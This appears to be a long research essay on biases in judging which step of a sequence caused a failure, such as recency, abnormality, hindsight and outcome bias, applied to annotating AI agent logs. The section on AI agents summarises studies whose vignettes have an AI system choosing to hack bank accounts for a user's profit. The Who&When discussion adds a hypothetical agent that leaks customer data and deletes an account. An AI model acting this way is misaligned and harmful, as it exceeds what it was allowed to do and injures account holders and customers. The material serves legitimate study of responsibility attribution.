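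Accountability probably explains much of the effect of broken rules, at least when the question is about a person. It can't explain why people give more credit to an unlikely roll of the dice, since nobody holds dice accountable. The explanation based on imagined alternatives covers both kinds of case and also predicted the reversal. The difference matters for step labels because a clearer question may be enough for a judge who misunderstood it, but a judge who imagines a skewed set of alternatives could understand the question perfectly and still give a skewed answer.

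### When it makes sense to pick the unusual step

Picking out abnormal causes can be useful. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, discuss the view that people look for causes that would produce the same result in other situations. Oxygen is present in many places where nothing burns, so naming it does little to help prevent the next fire. Someone debugging an agent also wants to prevent the next failure. The agent could not have sent the wrong refund report without opening the ticket, but nobody would fix the problem by telling it not to open tickets.

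An unusual action can also be evidence about whoever took it. Langenhoff and colleagues (2021) asked people how surprising and how important individual votes in a political committee were, and the answers predicted how responsible other participants held the voters. A surprising vote is better evidence of the voter's character than a vote along party lines. Similarly, an odd command may be a sign of a habit that will cause trouble on another task. That is a reason to look into the command, but it doesn't show that the command lowered the chance of success on the current task.

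Rarity affects even advantage, because advantage compares an action with the agent's own average. In the refund report, where the agent checks the date one time in four, skipping the check has an advantage of −0.20. If the agent instead checked nine times in ten, with the same chances of success after checking and after not checking, the value before step 4 would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82. Skipping the check would then have an advantage of −0.72, even though its consequences would be the same, because the agent's average would be higher.

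So a judge who is asked about advantage should rate a rare mistake more harshly than a common one with the same consequences. Rare here means rare for that agent at that point in the task, but an annotator who has read only a few trajectories is more likely to judge by what would be unusual for a person. A harmless action doesn't get a negative advantage just because it is rare, since there is no loss for the rarity to magnify.

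People's judgments depart from this standard when either of two errors would be enough for failure. If the errors occur independently, a rarer first error raises the chance of failure further above what was expected, so its advantage is more negative. Yet people rate a rare event as less of a cause in such cases. Icard and colleagues note that Spellman's rule has the same problem. It predicts higher ratings for abnormal events when both events are needed, but not the lower ratings when either is enough.

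### How the counterfactual effect size model works

Quillien's counterfactual effect size model treats recency and abnormality as two influences on the same process of imagining alternatives. Quillien and Lucas describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Take each event that does not depend on the others. With probability s, called its stability, leave it as it actually was. Otherwise draw it again from its prior, meaning how likely it was before anyone knew what happened.
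2. Work out the result from the rules of the situation.
3. Repeat this many times to get a large set of imagined worlds.
4. Measure how strongly each event is correlated with the result across those worlds. In simple cases, where nothing influences both the event and the result, this correlation is the event's causal strength.

A correlation of 1 means that the result occurs whenever the event does and never without it, and 0 means that the event gives no information about the result. People may not literally draw samples in their heads, and Quillien and Lucas treat sampling as a convenient way to describe the calculation.

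For an event that did happen, the first step gives:

chance of the event in an imagined world = s + (1 − s) × prior

If someone draws a green ball from a box in which one ball in ten is green, and the stability s is 0.5, she draws green again in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the imagined worlds. The model gives later events a lower stability and unusual events a lower prior, so both are absent from more of the imagined worlds. Breaking a rule can also lower the prior, even if people break the rule often, because the prior here represents normality in general.

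Suppose an agent makes two independent errors and fails only because it made both. If the errors occur in the imagined worlds with probabilities a and b, the strength of the error with probability a is:

√[b(1 − a) / (1 − ab)]

Let the early error have a probability of 0.95 and the late one 0.60. These are the values for two errors with priors of 0.5 and stabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. In 1,000 imagined attempts, the average numbers are:

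| | Late error happens | Late error missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early error happens | 570 fail | 380 succeed |
| Early error missing | 30 succeed | 20 succeed |

The late error predicts failure very well. Of the 600 attempts that include it, 570 fail, and none of the other 400 do. The early error is just as necessary for failure, but it happens in 950 of the 1,000 attempts, and 380 of those succeed. The strengths are about 0.26 for the early error and 0.94 for the late one.

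If either error is enough to cause failure, 980 of the attempts fail. Without the late error, 380 of 400 attempts still fail, so the late error hardly seems to matter. Without the early error, only 30 of 50 fail. The strengths are now about 0.62 for the early error and 0.17 for the late one, which matches the reversal Henne and colleagues found in overdetermined cases.

The same arithmetic applies to abnormality. In the second row below, both events have a stability of 0.5, but the usual event has a prior of 0.9 and the unusual one has a prior of 0.1. The last two rows combine these priors with a stability of 0.9 for the early event and 0.2 for the late one.

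| Event A and event B | Chance in imagined worlds | Strengths if both needed | Strengths if either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, late | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.94 | 0.62, 0.17 |
| Usual, unusual | 0.95, 0.55 | 0.24, 0.95 | 0.66, 0.17 |
| Early and usual, late and unusual | 0.99, 0.28 | 0.06, 0.99 | 0.85, 0.05 |
| Early and unusual, late and usual | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.27, 0.29 |

When the result needed both events and the later one is unusual, the later one gets nearly all the credit. When the earlier event is the unusual one, the two tendencies almost cancel out. In one such case from the experiment with Alice and Zoe, Zoe broke the rule and logged in first. Participants still favored Zoe as the cause by a wide margin, so the broken rule must have counted for more than a prior of 0.1 does in this table.

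### How well the model fits people's judgments

The best evidence that recency works through stability comes from a story about a package. Anna puts an unlabeled package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. Thanawala and Erb (2024) told this story with the actions in four orders and asked how much Anna and Clara had each caused the package to arrive. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, fitted the model to these ratings without specifying in advance which events should be more stable. The fitted stabilities were 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. On this account, people nearly always keep the first event as it was but usually draw the last one again.

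Quillien and colleagues compared the counterfactual model with a simpler response-bias model, in which people add some causal credit for lateness. The models' predictions differ most when the order is Anna, Clara, Brad. Participants favored Anna over Clara, as the counterfactual model predicts, whereas the response-bias model predicts the opposite because Clara acts later. Brad acts last in this order, so people often imagine him leaving the scanner off, and then it makes no difference whether Clara unplugs it.

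The full model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.88 across all the orders, compared with 0.81 for the response-bias model. A third model, in which people could not be more inclined to change later events than earlier ones, reached 0.64. The full model also scored 10.0 points higher than the response-bias model, with a standard error of 6.5, on a measure of how well each model predicts answers it was not fitted to. This lead is modest and rests on one story with eight average ratings. Quillien and colleagues also inferred the stabilities from the causal ratings, so the result is not independent evidence of what participants imagined.

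Thanawala and Erb also found that nearly all participants, including those who gave Anna a low causal rating, agreed that the package would not have arrived without her. They saw this as a problem for counterfactual theories. Quillien and colleagues reply that an event can be necessary and still have low causal strength, like the early error in the example with 1,000 attempts. A judge labeling an agent's steps may therefore correctly say that the agent would have succeeded without a certain step and still give that step little of the blame.

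Quillien and Lucas tested the other half of the model, which concerns probability, with games of chance. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and needs two colored balls to win. One urn has 1 colored ball in 20, another has 10 and the third has 19. When the player drew a colored ball from all three, participants gave the draw from the middle urn the highest causal rating (6.52 out of 9), followed by the rarest draw (5.52) and the most likely one (5.12). When the player won with colored balls from only the first two urns, the rarest draw got 7.65 and the middle one 6.36. People therefore do not always give the most unusual event the highest rating. The model predicted both patterns, with a correlation of 0.99 across the five averages, compared with 0.67 for the formula of Icard and colleagues.

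A smaller study with 37 participants distinguished the two theories more directly. A player drew colored balls from all four urns when three would have been enough, so no single draw was necessary. In this case, the formula of Icard and colleagues predicts higher ratings for the likely draws. Participants instead rated the unlikely draws 6.45 and the likely ones 5.35, as the correlation model predicts.

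The newest test gave less favorable results. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, and fitted the models to 56 judgments from each student. For the causal ratings, the predictions of the two best models, one of which was the stability model, correlated with the average answers at about 0.95. The correlation averaged only 0.73 when it was calculated for each student separately. The students' stabilities ranged from almost 0 to above 0.75, and a model that leaves out what actually happened gave the best fit for about a fifth of them. The models also gave too little weight to the most distant cause when all four hormones were present. An average stability may therefore describe a large group of annotators quite well but predict any one annotator's judgments poorly.

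People's answers to counterfactual questions can also depend on what they have already been asked. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a model of these order effects on existing data. The best one also allowed backtracking, which means changing an event's causes along with the event. An annotator who imagines that the agent had the right total at step 4 might backtrack and suppose that it had also opened the right table at step 2, so that her answer about step 4 would partly be about step 2.

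### Steps 3 and 5 of the refund report

Step 3 of the refund report was an unusual but harmless command. The model assigns such a step a strength of exactly zero. The report comes out the same with or without the command in every imagined world, so the command has no correlation with failure, however rare or late it is. Quillien and Lucas assume that people normally set such events aside before they compare causes, just as they would ignore the color of the trees when considering what started a forest fire.

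A judge who blames step 3 for the failure must therefore wrongly believe that it had some effect. Suppose she thinks that the command corrupted the figures and that a date check would have caught the problem. She then sees the command and the missing check as both necessary for the failure. If both have a stability of 0.5, the command has a prior of 0.1, and skipping the check has its real frequency of 0.75, the model gives the command a strength of 0.87 and the missing check 0.36. A small misunderstanding about what a command does can make a harmless step look like the main cause, because the step's rarity magnifies the mistake. She might also mark step 3 down because she thinks the agent should not run odd commands, but that would be a judgment about wrongness rather than causation.

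For step 5, the answer again depends on which result the judge is considering. The model gives sending the report no share of the blame for the failed task, but for someone to receive a wrong report, the agent had to both run the wrong query at step 2 and send the report at step 5. For this example, we leave the missing date check as it was and assume that the agent opens the wrong table one time in ten. We also assume a stability of 0.9 for step 2 and 0.2 for step 5.

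If the judge regards sending the report as routine, with a prior of 0.95, the wrong table gets a strength of 0.83 and sending gets 0.54. If she thinks the agent could just as easily have held the report back, with a prior of 0.5, the wrong table gets 0.34 and sending gets 0.90. The last step therefore draws most of the blame only if the judge can easily imagine the agent not taking it. That is more likely when the final action looks like a deliberate choice, such as issuing a refund or deleting an account, than when it is a routine message at the end of a task.

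## How knowing the result changes judgments of the actions before it

Knowing the results can also lead people to judge identical steps differently. In the twin refund reports, the agent queried the wrong table at step 2 both times, but one report was wrong and the other was right by luck.

A judge who knows that a report was wrong might mark step 2 more harshly than she would in the lucky twin, for any of these reasons:

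- Hindsight bias: she thinks the query left a 0.10 chance of success instead of the actual 0.30, or that anyone could have seen the problem coming.
- Outcome bias: she accepts that the chance was 0.30 in both cases, but still rates the query as a worse decision in the unlucky one.
- Weight on harm: she thinks the two queries were equally bad decisions, but assigns more blame or punishment when someone received a wrong figure.

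Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because we rarely know exactly what those people knew, and serious harm is a clue that they were negligent. But a judge who gives weight to harm when labeling steps is no longer assessing whether a step was wrong or how far it lowered the chance of success.

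### Rating a decision when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey tried to isolate outcome bias by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. In one story, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man recovers or dies depending on the version of the story.

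Twenty students rated the decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one matching pair of cases, they rated a physician's decision to operate on a man 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matching pairs, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version of each case, since many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

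Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take results into account. Seven said no, but as a group these seven still gave higher ratings after good results. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four showed the effect. Intending to ignore results therefore does little to prevent the effect, which is one argument for hiding results from judges.

Participants in a medical study may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid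 $300.

In the last experiment, participants tended to judge a person's choices by the result, even with a good reason to judge the opposite way. A student draws a card for herself and a partner, and both win $20 if it is red. She can use an ordinary deck or a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. She tries the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense if her first card was black than if it was red, because a black card suggests the mystery deck has fewer red cards. Yet when she won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let her choose for them and one became less willing. When she lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each of these participants saw only one version, so comparing versions cannot have suggested to them that the result mattered.

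Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found some support for this, but this shift in attention could not explain the whole effect. They also suggested that people overuse the generally useful rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions.

The finding has held up in a much larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people each read one version of the bypass story. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. This is a large effect, with the two averages 1.10 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

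Participants in this replication were much more willing to defend the use of results. When asked whether they should take the result into account, they averaged more than 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Only 44 people said the result probably or definitely should not count, and it still affected even their ratings of the decision (d = 0.64).

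Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so neither shows whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them. *Moral Hindsight* describes a study of moral dilemmas that did include such a group. Compared with people who were still uncertain about the outcome, those who knew that an action had caused harm judged it less permissible, and those who knew that it had caused no harm judged it more permissible. A judge may therefore rate step 2 too leniently in the lucky twin as well as too harshly in the unlucky one.

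### How predictable the result seems afterwards

In the classic demonstration of hindsight bias, published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short passage about a historical event or a patient in therapy and estimated the probability of four possible results. One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students did not learn how the war ended, while others read a final sentence that gave one of the four results as the true one, though this was usually false.

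Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who did not know the result gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 38.4%. Across the six versions of the experiment, each of the 24 reported results seemed more likely to the people who thought it had occurred. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

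The result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated this fact's relevance 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had won. A judge reading an agent's trajectory might similarly overlook the missing date check when the report is right and see it as the turning point when the report is wrong.

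Fischhoff concedes that some of this could be legitimate learning, since readers can learn something about such wars from a Gurkha victory. He therefore asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, and others to estimate what uninformed students had said. Both groups overestimated what they or others would have known. Learning about wars cannot justify that mistake, because both groups were asked how people would answer without knowing the result.

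Later studies suggest the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or a d of roughly 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average d of 0.39 across 95 studies. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60, and two failures from 2024 and 2025.

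### Wrongness, blame and moral luck

Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of something outside that person's control. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery used a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filled bath while she answers the phone. When she returns five minutes later, he has drowned in one version and is standing where she left him in the other.

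When each participant read only one ending, the drowning raised ratings of how wrong the mother's action was (d = 0.44), how blameworthy she was (0.39) and, most of all, how much punishment she deserved (0.79). Cushman (2008) had found that results strongly affect judgments of blame and punishment but only marginally affect judgments of wrongness and permissibility. He explains this with two processes. One responds mainly to what the person believed and intended, and largely determines whether people judge the action wrong. The other responds to the harm the person caused, and judgments of blame and punishment depend on both processes. On this account, a judge should find step 2 equally wrong in both twins but may blame the agent more for the wrong report.

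Kneer and Machery agree that there are two processes, but they group blame with wrongness rather than with punishment. They showed another 95 people both endings of the bath story. The share who rated the mother the same in both was 89% for wrongness, 87% for blame and 96% for permissibility, but only 64% for punishment. In a second story, a toymaker uses paint without testing it for lead, and children either die or come to no harm. The shares for that story were 89% for wrongness, 83% for blame, 90% for permissibility and 55% for punishment. The disagreement with Cushman may be partly about wording, since he asked about "blame" and the later studies asked whether someone was "blameworthy".

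Kneer and Machery conclude that most people do not judge an unlucky person's action to be more wrong or more blameworthy than a lucky person's. They argue that moral luck therefore poses no puzzle for these two judgments. Philosophers have long treated it as a puzzle because people seem to blame the unlucky person more while also believing that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control.

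People who see both endings may give matching answers just to be consistent, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did. Kneer and Machery avoided this problem by also asking 121 people about the principle without telling them any stories. About three-quarters agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy, whatever happens by chance, but only just over half said that they deserve equal punishment. So most people reject moral luck for blame when they think about it directly, while a large minority accept it for punishment. People who see a single case often judge as though they accepted it for both.

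An annotator labeling one trajectory usually sees a single case. The wording of the label probably matters too. The −1 label that Fan and colleagues use covers steps that are "incorrect or harmful", which gives a judge more reason to count the harm than "incorrect" alone would.

### How much of the effect on blame comes from hindsight

People who learned that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who learned that he was safe. They also saw the mother as more negligent, agreeing more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely. But they were no more inclined to say that she actually knew or believed this.

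In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń found a similar pattern using a story about a strawberry farmer who renovates her workers' kitchens instead of installing flood protection. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Participants blamed the farmer more when the flood happened, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for how foreseeable they thought the flood was and how negligent they thought the farmer was. About two-thirds of the effect on punishment remained after the same adjustment.

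Analyses like this rely on correlations, so they can't rule out that some participants first wanted to blame the farmer and then called the flood foreseeable to justify it. A better test is to change people's beliefs about the probability and see whether blame changes too. Kneer and Skoczeń did this in several ways and repeated the experiments with a story about a man who speeds through an intersection and may hit another car. The table gives the effect of a bad ending as Cohen's d.

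| What participants saw | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Speeding: blame | Speeding: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| One ending, after first rating the probability of harm | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One ending, with the probability given by an expert | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Both endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | Below 0.28 | 0.74 |

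Asking participants to rate the probability before they learned the ending did not reliably reduce the ending's effect on their judgments, and in the speeding story the effect on blame was slightly larger. But when an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%, the ending no longer had a significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence, and its effect on blame fell by almost half. Hindsight therefore seems to cause a good part of the effect on blame, but perhaps not all of it. More than half of the participants still put the probability above 5%, so some of the remaining effect may come from people who did not fully accept the expert's figure.

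For an annotator, a note saying that agents in this position succeed 30% of the time would serve the same purpose as the expert. These results suggest that the note would narrow the gap between the twins but not close it, particularly if the annotator thinks of a harsh label as a punishment.

### Evidence from professional judges

Experience does not seem to remove these effects. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

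Some studies use sport, where luck can play a large part in the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it. Kausel and colleagues (2019) studied ratings of footballers in penalty shootouts. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites the shootout study as evidence of outcome bias outside the laboratory.

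Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's trust in an automated assistant. In each trial, 75 participants chose which of two pictures they had seen earlier, saw the assistant's recommendation and then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation reduced their trust more when their final answer was also wrong. This could be outcome bias, since the recommendation was equally wrong either way. But with only two options, people whose final answer was wrong must have agreed with the wrong recommendation, so they may have trusted the assistant more beforehand and had more trust to lose.

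### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its result, because a judge often cannot see everything the decision-maker knew, and bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. Baron and Hershey agree that if we know only the result, it is reasonable to suspect that a disaster followed from poor decisions. They therefore count the use of results as bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information.

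This defense does not work for the roulette wheel, where there was nothing else to know. It might work for the bath story, which never states the risk. If a reader is unsure how dangerous it is to leave a child by a bath, a drowning is a reason to raise her estimate and a safe return is a reason to lower it. By Bayes' rule, the gap between her estimates after the two endings should be:

gap = variance of her beliefs about the risk / [average estimate × (1 − average estimate)]

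The observed estimates of 59% and 47% fit a reader whose initial estimate averaged about 53%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. That much uncertainty is not unusual for such a vague story, so the 12-point gap does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that such gaps are a bias because they mostly disappear when people see both endings. About 80% of participants who saw both gave the two farmers nearly the same probability of a flood. But people reasoning well would do this too, because they would know that the farmers faced the same risk and would apply whatever they learned from the flood to both. The expert's estimate is better evidence of bias, because a reader who accepts the 5% figure has no reason to infer a higher risk from the flood.

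The refund report shows how far a failure should lower a rating. Suppose that the judge's log shows that the agent queried a refunds table at step 2, but not which year the table covered. As before, the agent opens the wrong table one time in ten and then succeeds with probability 0.30, and its overall chance of success is 0.80. In 1,000 attempts, the average numbers are:

| | Report wrong | Report right |
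|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | 70 | 30 |
| Right table | 130 | 770 |

Before the judge knows the result, she should think there is a 10% chance that the agent opened the wrong table. Of the 200 wrong reports, 70 came from the wrong table, so learning that the report is wrong should raise her estimate to 35%. Of the 800 correct reports, only 30 came from the wrong table, so learning that the report is correct should lower her estimate to just under 4%.

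Suppose she gives step 2 a score of 10 for the right table and 0 for the wrong one, and when she is unsure, she averages the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her score should be 9.0 before she learns the result, 6.5 after a failure and about 9.6 after a success. If she gives it 4.0 after a failure, 2.5 points of the 5-point drop are reasonable and the other 2.5 are bias.

The reasonable part shrinks as the judge becomes surer of what happened. If the table's name had already made her 90% sure it was the wrong table, a failure would raise this only to about 98%, and her score should fall from 1.0 to 0.2. If the log shows the year, she should give step 2 a score of 0 in both twins, and any difference between the two scores is bias.

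Agents' logs usually record such details, although a hurried judge may miss them. Even after a failure, there is a 65% chance that the agent opened the right table. The wrong report is therefore a good reason for the judge to check which table the agent opened, but marking step 2 down without checking would usually penalize a correct step.

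## What people do when the sequence belongs to an AI agent

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged other people, coins or dice. An annotator who reads an AI agent's log is judging software, and may not judge its actions as she would a person's. A few experiments have tested how people assign blame when an AI system takes part in a sequence of actions. Several teams of experts have also read the logs of agents' failed attempts and marked the step where each one went wrong.

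### When the AI system acts last

The story about the AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for a user comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, which reports five studies. The system acted after the user, so its higher blame rating could have been a recency effect. The second study tested this by varying who made which choices. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100.

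| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI system did the hacking in all three versions, so its position in the sequence cannot explain why the user got more of the blame in the first version. Participants mainly blamed whoever had chosen to hack. Whether the system had also chosen the goal did not significantly affect how much of a cause they considered it to be.

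The third study swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts, the person's average blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same decision. When the AI system ordered the hacking and the person carried it out, participants still blamed the person more. They seem to have accepted following instructions as an excuse for an AI system but not for a person.

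An annotator may therefore mark a harmful step less harshly if the user asked for it than if the agent chose it on its own. That makes sense if the label is meant to measure blame, but if it is meant to measure how much the step reduced the chance of success, it should be the same in both cases.

The fifth study comes closest in the series to testing recency within a single agent. Its AI system had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, 80 participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model (78.4 against 68.7) and as more blameworthy (79.3 against 69.9). But their answers about how likely the theft would have been without each part did not differ significantly. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings of cause and blame did not differ significantly either. The tool acted later,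 but it also did the stealing, so lateness is only one possible explanation for its higher ratings. Many agents' logs present the same difficulty, because the plan comes early and the action that does the damage comes late.

Splitting the system in two also halved the user's causal rating, from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Adding a careless developer to the story lowered the user's ratings too, but hardly changed those of the AI system. Blame for one participant can therefore depend on how many others are in the story. Something similar could happen with steps, since one logging system may record a search as one step and another as four, but these studies did not test that.

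### Sharing the driving

Many agents work with a person, and the two hand control back and forth. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which Jane and an AI driving assistant failed to reach her workplace on time. Jane knew which roads were closed and the assistant knew where traffic was congested, but neither had the other's information or knew about accidents. At one point in each trip, the assistant asked Jane to decide who should drive the rest of the way. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Jane and the assistant each were for the delay.

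The researchers predicted Jane's rating from two quantities and their product. One was the chance that they would have arrived on time if she had made the other decision. The other was how likely she had been to make that other decision, given what she knew. With p as the chance of success she saw in her actual choice and q as the chance she saw in the alternative, the model gives:

probability of the alternative = e^(8q) / (e^(8p) + e^(8q))

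Suppose Jane thought her choice had a 0.4 chance of success and the alternative 0.7. The model then assigns a 92% probability to her choosing the alternative, so her actual choice was very unexpected. In this model, a decision is unexpected when it looked bad given Jane's own information. The result is therefore hard to compare with studies of rare coin tosses and dice rolls, where an unusual event is not a mistake.

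The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of Jane, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that only counted how long she drove. Expectation accounted for most of the model's accuracy. A version that used only expectation predicted new answers almost as well as the full model (5.0 points worse, standard error 3.6), while a version that used only the chance of success after the other decision did much worse (54.8 points, standard error 10.5).

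The 16 commutes formed eight pairs. The drives within a pair were identical, but traffic elsewhere on the map differed, so Jane's other option would have worked in only one of the two. Jane did not know about this difference. Participants held her 6.5 points more responsible when the other option would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero. The difference in traffic affects whether her decision caused the delay but not whether she decided well, and most participants seem to have judged how well she decided.

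Participants judged the assistant differently. Its average ratings correlated at 0.96 with the time it had spent driving, although they varied little between trips. The correlation was only 0.64 for the model based on what would have happened without the assistant. Even for Jane, driving time best explained the answers of 21 of the 50 participants. If annotators judge agents this way, they will tend to blame whichever agent, or whichever phase of the work, takes up most of the log.

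Across all the trips, participants held Jane more responsible than the assistant, which is reasonable because she had the final say. But they still held the assistant partly responsible. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), who also found that people hold AI assistants responsible.

### Fixing the wrong decision after a loss

The participants who rated Jane had no stake in the result, but those in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) had made the decisions themselves and needed to work out what to change. Twenty-six people each played six rounds of a naval game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, they divided their five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another how many to use for attack.

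Players could see a scoreboard throughout, but the final score depended on a series of launches. The timing of the defense affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and all together. The attack adviser favored an early attack, and its timing had less effect on the score.

Players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a game with a final score of zero, even when they left their defense as it was. They were more likely to keep attacking early after a better game. So they tended to abandon the advice that mattered less and keep the defense that was losing them points. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame.

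The evidence for that reading is thin. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main analysis used only 27 pairs of consecutive games, 11 of which began with an early attack and a bad score. The analysis also appears to count players who kept their timing along with those who changed it. If so, its significance tests partly reflect how many players started with each timing, rather than how readily they switched.

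We also don't know whom the players blamed. They filled in questionnaires about each adviser's mistakes, but Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from play and did not analyze the answers. A player who delays an attack has more aircraft in reserve for defense, so delaying might have been a reasonable response to a loss. The "best" defense is only the one that scored best in these games. The experiment gives a plausible picture of how people correct the wrong part of a long sequence, but an annotator with a complete log and no 30-second deadline may do better.

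### The decisive error in Who&When

For many datasets of failed agents, annotators have to name one step, and they usually cannot rate everyone involved on a scale. The best known of these datasets, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed attempts to answer research questions. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe its two parts in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In 58 attempts, an orchestrator directed a fixed team of agents that browsed the web, read files and wrote code. In the other 126, a manager put together a new team of experts for each question. Human annotators labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

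A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To put this formally, let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(t) be the trajectory that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. The label then goes to:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

Under the formal definition, the label therefore goes to the earliest step whose correction would have saved the attempt. But the written guideline also required annotators to choose the most serious mistake, which can be a different step. Suppose an agent picks a slow website, which adds one minute, and later spends ten minutes on a search that could not help. It misses its deadline by 30 seconds. Correcting either choice would have saved the attempt, so the slow website gets the label under the formal definition, but almost anyone looking for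 the most serious mistake would choose the pointless search.

The two rules also give different results in overdetermined cases, such as the agent that leaks a customer's data and later deletes the account. Correcting only one of the two acts still leaves a failure, so neither is a decisive error under the formal definition. An annotator who follows the guideline can still choose whichever act seems worse.

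The instructions for automated judges on the same dataset have this ambiguity too. One prompt requires the judge to identify the step where the first mistake occurred, and another requires the most critical mistake. The first prompt also requires the judge to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the dataset, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure. They were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion and voting.

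Some of that doubt comes from gaps in the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 184 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably locate the error from such a log. If an agent reports a wrong figure, for example, the log may not show whether it misread its source or received the wrong figure from another agent. The error would be at a different step in each case, and even a careful reader of the log could not tell which.

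### One failure, several correct labels

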